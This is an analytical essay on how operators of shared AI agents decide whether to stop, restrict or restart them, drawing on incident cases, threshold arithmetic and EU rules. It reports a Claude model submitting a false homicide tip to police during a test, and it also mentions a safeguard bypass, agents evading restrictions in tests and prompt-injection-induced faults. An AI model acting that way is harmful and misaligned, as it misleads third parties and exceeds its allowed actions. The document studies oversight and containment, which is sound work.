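The widest of these stops followed an export-control order that applied to only some users. Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either one, wherever they were, after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

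Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later. For Willison, access ended about four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

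Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent built on Fable 5 would probably have failed at its next call to the model, even in the middle of a task. Switching to Opus 4.8 could keep the agent running, but it would move every customer to a different model without a trial release. An operator can prepare by testing a backup model and deciding which tasks it may take over. For example, it may be safe for the backup to answer questions, while refunds could wait for a person.

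Anthropic could not withdraw the models everywhere by itself, because cloud companies also sell access to them. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. An operator may have to check several access routes before it knows that a stop is complete.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology companies, some of which use such models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic objected that the reported weakness was narrow and that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is one side in the dispute, but its objection to the scale of the response does not depend on the details. The stop removed one version, and older models remained available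 throughout.

Access was restored more gradually than it had been stopped. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, after 19 days, and was to return to the cloud platforms as soon as possible. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. With the filter, Anthropic could block one kind of request instead of cutting off every user, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

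### Anthropic cut off the internet in its tests

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One reason was that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

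Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model therefore had to judge whether a false tip was destructive. Blocking all form submissions in the software would have made that judgement unnecessary.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police department's notification of the false tip went to spam and that Anthropic found the case in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay did little damage because the police had not passed the tip on for investigation, but a more convincing tip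 could have misled detectives for weeks.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact of this and the related cases minimal, but it cut off internet access for every internal evaluation, not only those like the one that produced the tip. The suspension is to last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This condition helps explain the wide scope, because a company with poor monitoring cannot tell which of its other tests are safe to continue.

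Tying the restart to a condition has an advantage over setting a date, because the date may arrive before the repair is ready. The condition still needs to be measurable. For example, an operator might plant 100 harmful actions in a test and require its monitoring to catch at least 95 within an hour.

The suspension is weaker evidence of how a company would treat paying customers, because it applied to Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic bore most of the consequences, and customers kept their agents. Cutting off a commercial agent's internet access would disrupt customers' work and could lead some of them to leave.

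### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases by how long the problem went undetected and how widely the company responded. Detection time isn't a useful measure for ServiceNow's flaw, which no one is known to have exploited, or for the order on Anthropic's models, which began with a legal demand.

| Case | Time to detection | First scope | Final scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
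| Espionage accounts, 2025 | Unclear | Accounts already identified | More accounts, plus better detection for all users | Misuse by an attacker |
| Drift, 2025 | 12 days | Salesforce connection, all customers | All connections, then the whole product | Stolen tokens |
| Asana, 2025 | About 34 days | Agent connector, all customers | Unchanged | Data could cross between customers |
| ServiceNow, 2025–26 | No known harm | Update to most hosted copies | Updates for the remaining copies too | Outsiders could impersonate users |
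| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Does not apply | Both models, all users | Unchanged until a gradual restart | Government order and no nationality check |
| Internet access in tests, 2026 | 72 days for the false tip | All internal evaluations | Unchanged | Monitoring had not proved reliable |

The 12-day figure for Drift covers the time from the first known theft to the first stop. Counting the attacker's time in Salesloft's GitHub account would add months. The figure for the false tip ends when Anthropic found the tip, but the police didn't hear about it until nine days later.

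In all three cases with a known delay, operators took much longer to detect the problem than to switch something off. By comparison, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the earlier GPT-4o, after roughly two days of full use. So operators may limit damage more by improving monitoring than by building a faster switch. This would not hold for an attack that does most of its harm in the first few minutes.

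The companies also stopped more than the fault required when they could not separate the affected users or tasks from the rest. Anthropic could have restricted fewer people if it had been able to verify nationality. An operator that does not record which customers use a tool may have to switch it off for everyone, even if the fault affects only the 20 customers who use yen.

Drift is the only case here in which a company clearly had to widen a stop after underestimating the problem. The other companies may still have chosen the wrong scope. A stop that covers everyone from the beginning cannot get much wider, and nobody learns whether a narrower one would have worked. A company can also underestimate the scope of a problem without changing the stop. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search of its test logs missed one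 of the four break-ins.

These six cases are a selected sample, because a company is more likely to publish an incident if it exposed personal data, an outsider discovered it or the service visibly disappeared. Security researchers and journalists also have more reason to investigate a stolen token than a badly worded refund rule. None of the six began with a business agent making ordinary mistakes, although such incidents may be much more common.

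Narrow stops are especially easy to miss. If an operator stops the agent for a single customer once a week and for all customers once every three years, it makes about 156 single-customer stops for each global one, but the public may hear only about the global stop. Companies also have little reason to announce that they stopped an agent over a false alarm, or that they considered a stop and decided against it. Public cases can therefore show how particular stops worked, but not how often operators choose each kind of stop or how often they choose wrongly.

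## When should a stop cover every customer?

When an operator has to decide how many customers to cut off, it rarely knows whether other customers share the fault. It can still choose sensibly by comparing the harm those customers may be suffering with the harm that taking away their agent would cause.

### The break-even point

Suppose one customer has a confirmed fault and the operator has already stopped the agent there. Whether to stop it for the others depends on three figures:

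- *q* is the chance that the other customers have the fault now.
- *H* is the expected harm per customer-hour if they do.
- *C* is the cost per customer-hour of stopping the agent, such as delayed work and overtime.

If the agent keeps running for *N* customers during the *T* hours that a repair takes, the expected harm is *q* × *H* × *N* × *T*. Stopping it costs *C* × *N* × *T*, whether or not the fault is there. *N* and *T* appear on both sides and cancel, so a global stop is worth it when:

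**q × H > C, or equivalently q > C ÷ H**

In an invented case, *C* is $50 and *H* is $200. The harm would be about that high if half of an average customer's refunds were 100 times too large and a normal refund was $24. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. In the earlier example, one strange refund meant a 20% chance of a shared fault. That is below the threshold, so it supports stopping the agent only for the customer who complained, where the fault is certain and a stop prevents $200 of harm an hour at a cost of $50. A second report from an unrelated customer raised the chance of a shared fault to 93%, which supports a global stop.

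For 1,000 customers and a six-hour repair, a global stop costs $300,000. Carrying on has an expected cost of $240,000 at a probability of 20% and about $1.1 million at 93%. With ten customers, each amount is a hundredth as large, so the decisions are the same. Large and small operators therefore need equally strong evidence for a global stop, because both costs rise in proportion to the number of customers.

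*C* and *H* will usually be guesses, and the decision at 20% is more sensitive to them than the decision at 93%. At 93%, a global stop is right as long as *H* is above $54. At 20%, raising *H* from $200 to just over $250 would reverse the decision.

If *H* is lower than *C*, the threshold is above 100% and a full stop is never worth it. If customers can recover 90% of the overpaid refunds at little cost, for example, *H* falls to $20, which is less than *C*. Even an operator who is certain that every customer has the fault should then look for something cheaper than a full stop.

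### Restricting one tool for everyone

A cheaper measure is to keep the agent running but have a person approve each use of the risky tool, here the one that pays refunds. If this costs $5 per customer-hour and prevents as much harm as a full stop, the threshold is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. The chance after the first report is 20%, eight times the threshold, so the operator should require approval for every customer immediately.

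Approval may prevent only some of the harm, because busy staff may miss some of the wrong refunds or the agent may also be sending shoppers false information. If approval removes only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 5%, still well below the 20% from the first report. At 20%, approval is worthwhile as long as it removes more than an eighth of the harm.

The table gives the expected cost per customer-hour of each response, including any harm that remains:

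| Response for the other customers | 20% chance of a shared fault | 93% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $40 | $186 |
| Require approval, which removes half the harm | $25 | $98 |
| Require approval, which removes all the harm | $5 | $5 |
| Stop the agent | $50 | $50 |

The option of requiring approval also changes when a full stop makes sense. If approval removes half the harm, stopping the agent completely costs another $45 and prevents another $100 of harm if the fault is shared, so it is worth it only when the chance of a shared fault is above 45%. If approval removes all the harm, a full stop is never worth it. The 25% threshold therefore applies only when the operator's only choices are a full stop and carrying on. When the chance of a shared fault is 93%, a full stop beats approval only if approval removes less than about three quarters of the harm.

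*Article 12 Kill functionality*, the UK's copy of an EU rule, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A firm needs that information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm's kill function can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them.

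### When the number of customers and hours matters

*N* and *T* cancel only if harm and cost both grow in proportion to the number of customers and hours. The harm from a spreading fault grows faster than that. In the earlier example, the number of affected customers doubled every hour. Not counting the first customer, that means 57 customer-hours of exposure in six hours and 1,013 in ten. Suppose the operator could halt the spread by freezing the shared memory, at a cost of $1 per customer-hour for all 1,000 customers. For a six-hour repair, freezing costs $6,000 and prevents up to $11,400 of harm, so the threshold is about 53%. For a ten-hour repair, it costs $10,000 and prevents up to $202,600, so the threshold is about 5%. An operator who does not know how long the repair will take should therefore freeze the memory early.

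Some harm, such as the theft of a customer's records, happens only once and cannot be undone. Suppose the theft would happen within the first hour and cost each customer $600. If the repair takes an hour, a stop costs $50 per customer and the threshold is about 8%. If the repair takes six hours, the stop costs $300 per customer to prevent the same theft, and the threshold rises to 50%.

Stops and restarts also take time. Suppose a stop takes an hour to take effect, and service returns three hours after the repair. If the repair takes six hours, the stop prevents five hours of harm, but customers lose eight hours of service, which raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. If the repair takes two hours, the stop prevents one hour of harm and customers lose four hours of service, which raises the threshold to 100%. If stops and restarts were faster, weaker evidence would justify a global stop.

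Averages can also be misleading when a fault harms only some customers. If the refund fault affects only the 20 customers who use yen, *H* is $200 for each of them and zero for everyone else. The average over all 1,000 customers is $4, which is too low for the rule to support any stop, even though the rule supports stopping the agent for those 20. The operator should work out the threshold separately for each group that might have the fault.

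### Triggers for each kind of fault

Few people could estimate these figures well in the middle of an incident, so the operator should set its triggers in advance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, requires something similar. Firms must define alert thresholds that start their response to an incident, and must have containment measures suited to each type of incident. For a shared agent, the triggers could look like this:

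| Evidence | Likely fault | First response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report with no known cause | Unclear | Stop the agent for that customer and require approval for the tool everywhere | An unrelated customer reports the same fault, or an hour passes without an explanation |
| The customer's own rule or permission explains the error | Local | Per-customer stop until the customer corrects it | Other customers have the same setting |
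| One customer's agent acted on a false entry that another's wrote | Cross-customer spread | Freeze the shared memory for everyone and stop the agent for customers whose agents read the entry | The operator cannot tell whose agents read it |
| Unrelated customers on one version have the same narrow fault | Common cause | Roll back everyone on that version | The rollback fails or will take hours |
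| Someone has stolen a credential | Attack | Cancel that credential and every other one stored with it | The thief may still have access |

One confirmed case of a fault spreading between customers is enough to justify a stop for every customer, because it proves that a path between them is open. Waiting for a second case would only show that the fault had spread that way again.

One complaint is usually not enough evidence of a common-cause fault. But if the operator has just released a new version, one complaint may be enough for a rollback, because a rollback is much cheaper than a stop. If losing the new version's improvements costs customers $10 an hour, the threshold for a rollback is 5%.

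The trigger for stolen credentials is deliberately broad, because the first stop in the Drift thefts proved too narrow.

### Could someone fake a fault?

If two complaints can stop the agent for everyone, a dishonest customer could use them to shut down its competitors' agents. The customer might open two accounts and report the same invented fault from both, or provoke a real error by putting a prompt injection in its own documents.

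The second report raised the probability to 93% partly because such a report had only a 1% chance of arriving if the fault was local. If the possibility of fake reports raises that chance to 10%, the probability after the second report is about 56%. That is still well above the 25% threshold, so a determined attacker could cause a global stop that costs customers $50,000 an hour.

The operator can guard against fake reports by letting a customer's report trigger only a cheap restriction and requiring evidence from its own logs for a global stop. A fake report would then cost the hypothetical operator's customers $5,000 an hour in extra approvals. To confirm the fault, staff could rerun the failed task on a clean account or check recent refunds at a few unrelated customers. An attacker would find it much harder to change those customers' records than to write a complaint.

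If the fault is real, customers suffer harm during the check. At 93%, a ten-minute check costs about $23,000 more than an immediate stop. If approvals are already removing half the harm, the delay costs about $8,000. This seems a reasonable price for protection against fakes, as long as the check takes only ten minutes. Operators should practise the check, and skip it when their own monitoring has already found the fault at several customers.

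### Will people start ignoring the alarms?

If the operator gets one such report a week and 20% of them concern a shared fault, about 42 reports a year will be false alarms. People who see that many may start to dismiss them, and the staff who approve refunds may click "yes" without reading.

Many false alarms are acceptable when the response disrupts little. With a threshold of 2.5%, requiring approval is worthwhile even if almost 39 of every 40 alarms are false. For a full stop, with a threshold of 25%, the limit is three false alarms in four. Managers who judge the alarms by how many turn out to be true may therefore switch off a system that is worth keeping.

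That does not prevent fatigue, so the operator should also limit how much work each alarm creates for staff. The software can turn on approvals automatically and call an engineer only when the evidence gets stronger. It can hold only refunds above a certain size and mix in a few deliberately wrong ones to test whether staff are reading them. If staff catch only 10% of the test refunds, approval removes less than the one-eighth of harm it has to remove at 20%, and the operator should replace it with another measure, such as a fixed limit on refunds.

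The operator should record how each alarm ended and use the results to update its starting probability. If only two of 50 first reports involve a shared fault, a starting probability of 20% was probably much too high. DORA requires financial firms to review each major incident that disrupts their core activities, including how promptly staff responded to alerts and how well they escalated the problem. Reviewing false alarms in the same way would show whether staff were beginning to ignore alerts.

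### When stopping the agent is dangerous

For some customers, losing the agent is dangerous. A clinic's agent may pass urgent messages to nurses, and a payroll agent may be the only way wages go out on time. If an hour without the agent costs a clinic $1,000 while the fault would cost it $200, the threshold for stopping is a 500% chance of a fault. No probability can reach that, so the operator should keep the agent running for that clinic.

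The operator can meet this objection by using each customer's own *C* in the rule instead of an average. But important work often raises *H* as well. If the clinic's agent may be giving patients the wrong dose, *H* could be far above $1,000. So medical work is not by itself a reason to keep an agent running.

A good backup lowers *C*. If a receptionist can take over urgent messages within five minutes, a stop may do the clinic little more harm than it does a shop. The operator can also stop the dangerous tasks and keep the essential ones, for example by letting the agent forward messages but not change prescriptions. ESMA similarly wants firms with a single master switch to use gradual procedures that limit the risk of disorderly markets.

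Customers know best how much a stop would harm them, so the operator should ask them at sign-up which tasks must continue, who would take over and how long they could manage without the agent. DORA requires financial firms to assess the potential impact of severe disruptions, partly with numbers, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year, so a bank should already have an estimate. Some customers may exaggerate to avoid being stopped, so the operator could require proof of a tested backup before exempting anyone from an immediate full stop. Customers that would be badly harmed by an hour without the agent should want to test a backup anyway.

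### Warning customers and letting them choose

Many customers would prefer a warning to a stop. They know their own business, and some will accept a risk that others would not. A warning can also be better when the evidence is weak. Suppose customers take an average of three hours to read and act on it. If there is a 20% chance that the problem is real, the expected harm during those hours is $120 per customer, less than the $150 cost of stopping the agent. The expected harm rises to $558 at 93%, so stopping the agent is then the better choice.

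Once the evidence is strong, the operator can stop the agent and then let each customer turn it back on. This protects customers who are asleep or have missed the warning, and still leaves the final decision to them. The warning should give the suspected fault, the affected tools, the operator's estimate of *q* and a time for the next update. Customers can judge *C* and much of *H* for themselves, but they can't estimate *q* without knowing what is happening at other customers.

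Customers should not be able to restart the agent if doing so endangers someone else. When a fault can spread between customers, one who accepts the risk can pass the fault on to others who did not. A shop might also keep the agent running because it makes more money when the agent wrongly denies shoppers refunds. The operator then has to consider the harm to shoppers, even if the shop does not.

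### Restarting in stages

The repair may not have worked, so the operator should restart the agent for a few customers first, as in a trial release. Suppose the operator estimates a 40% chance that the repair failed, which is above the 25% threshold. Restarting the agent for everyone would then be a mistake, because the expected harm would be $80 per customer-hour, compared with $50 for keeping it stopped.

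Restarting one cell of 100 customers for an hour has an expected net cost of 100 × (80 − 50) = $3,000. Keeping the other 900 customers waiting costs $45,000 an hour, so it is worth finding out quickly whether the repair worked. The cell will perform about 830 tasks in that hour. If the fault still affects one task in 100 and monitoring notices half the cases, the chance of detecting no faults is only about 1.5%. An hour with no detected faults therefore reduces the chance that the repair failed from 40% to about 1%, and the operator can restart the rest. This test works only because the fault is common and shows up quickly.

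The first group of customers to get the agent back should include some who had the fault. Among the others, it makes sense to start with those for whom the stop does the most harm compared with the harm the fault could do. Requiring approval for refunds in the first few hours would reduce the harm if the repair failed.

Before restarting the agent, the operator has to remove false memories, replace stolen credentials and check any unfinished work. DORA requires financial firms to check and reconcile their data when they recover from an incident, and to restore backups on systems separate from the originals. An operator could likewise restore the agent's memory in a separate copy of the agent and test it there, so that a planted instruction can't immediately reach customers again.

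Work also piles up during a stop. After six hours, the hypothetical operator has about 50,000 tasks waiting. If its agent can work at one and a half times the normal rate, clearing them takes about 12 hours. Starting them all at once could overload the servers, as happened when Google's and AWS's systems recovered from their outages. Some tasks will also be out of date, because customers' staff may have paid urgent refunds by hand. The agent should check for these payments before it acts, or it will pay those refunds twice.

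### Should open-ended agents leave the market?

Some critics want a far wider stop than any single operator could make. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that current agents cannot be trusted and that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them, like cars with defective brakes. He wrote this on 10 October 2026, just after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. He wants the US government to impose a temporary recall and considers the government's request for more disclosure far too weak.

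Marcus treats the incidents at Anthropic much as an operator might treat a second complaint. Problems at OpenAI alone could have been one company's mistake, but similar problems at both suggest a common cause in how companies now build agents. This is good evidence that the problem is widespread, though the two companies are not fully independent because they use similar training methods and may copy each other's practices.

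The evidence on harm is less clear. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, acknowledges that most of the incidents then under review were not known to have caused real-world harm, but asks about the rest. The average harm could still be high if a very small share of incidents were catastrophic. For example, a one in 100 million chance per hour of a $10 billion disaster would add $100 to *H*, twice the $50 cost of stopping in the earlier example. Nobody has measured that probability, and people may disagree about a recall largely because they estimate it differently.

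Companies also have reasons to underestimate *H*, because they lose revenue when an agent stops but do not bear all the harm when it continues. Marcus quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI and thinks outsiders may imagine stronger safety measures than the company has. This supports having someone other than the operator decide whether to stop the agent when the possible harm reaches far beyond the operator's customers.

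The main difficulty with a recall is its cost, which Marcus does not estimate. A recall would also remove agents that have caused no trouble, including some that companies use to find and repair security flaws. The comparison with brakes is weaker on how a recall would end, because a mechanic can test a repaired brake, but no agreed test would show that an open-ended agent was safe enough to return. Without one, a temporary recall could last for years, or end when political pressure faded instead of when the agents had improved.

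Marcus had proposed a more gradual approach six weeks earlier. In an interview reported by Brangham (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he called for legally required best practices that would change over time, such as monitoring agents and making sure that test environments keep them off the internet. Companies that ignored these practices and caused harm would face criminal liability. The two proposals are compatible, since a recall could last until such rules were in force.

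In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed graded responses to dangerous models already in use, from restricting particular users or capabilities to shutting the model down. They also advised developers to establish with their customers in advance that such measures are allowed.

The threshold rule favours restricting agents over withdrawing them when a restriction removes most of the harm. An operator could let its agent read websites but require approval before it submits a form, logs in or uploads a file. That would have prevented the false police tip while leaving many useful tasks unaffected. If agents regularly got around the restrictions, as some have in tests, restrictions would not be enough and the case for withdrawing the agents would be much stronger.

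### What EU law requires

The main duties to stop and report in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, access to essential services and critical infrastructure. A shared agent that only handles a shop's refunds is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants may well be.

The Act uses "provider" for the company that supplies the system, usually the operator, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it, usually the customer. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, an operator with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and must also inform customers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the operator must investigate at once and tell the authorities.

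Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a customer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the operator and the authorities if the customer has reason to think the system may present such a risk, even when used as instructed. This duty applies regardless of how the harm compares with the harm from stopping. A customer may therefore have to stop using the agent after the first report, even if the operator calculates that it is better to leave it on. An operator likewise can't use the threshold rule to justify keeping an unlawful system running.

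These are the main duties, with their deadlines and the dates from which they apply:

| Duty | Who must act | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Operator | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk | Customer | No fixed number of days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
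| Report a serious incident with a high-risk system | Operator | 15 days, or less in some cases | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Report a major technology incident under DORA | Financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it | 17 January 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to systems used in the listed areas, and from August 2028 to systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or that help keep such products safe. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a new model counts as a significant design change, an agent that gets one every few months might lose the exemption quickly.

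The date for incident reports is easy to get wrong because the reporting duty and the rules that define high-risk systems start at different times. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the reporting duty. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting too. The Latvian document still lists the Commission's guidance on such reports as a draft.

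Operators will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. They will have two days if the incident is a widespread infringement of people's rights or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. Even two days is a long time for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, so these reports will help authorities investigate and warn others but will rarely shorten the incident.

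Under one provision, operators must tell the authorities about a serious incident before investigating it by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The rule restricts only investigations and does not forbid stopping the agent, but an operator would be wise to save the faulty version, its instructions and the relevant logs before rolling back.

Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). The 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty. If a fault in such a model affects several operators, the supplier may have to report it even if none of the operators' agents counts as high-risk.

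Financial firms already face much shorter deadlines. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting to the authorities. If a firm classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it must send the first notice within four hours of classifying it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month of the fuller report. Firms must also inform their clients without undue delay when a major incident affects the clients' financial interests.

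DORA also requires firms to design their network connections so that they can be cut instantly to keep a problem from spreading. A bank could then disconnect a shared agent without waiting for the operator. The bank remains fully responsible for its duties even when it buys the agent from someone else, so its contract should require the operator to warn it of a fault within hours and supply the details it needs for its reports. Those details should include which of the bank's tasks the fault affected, since the bank may not be able to tell from its own records.
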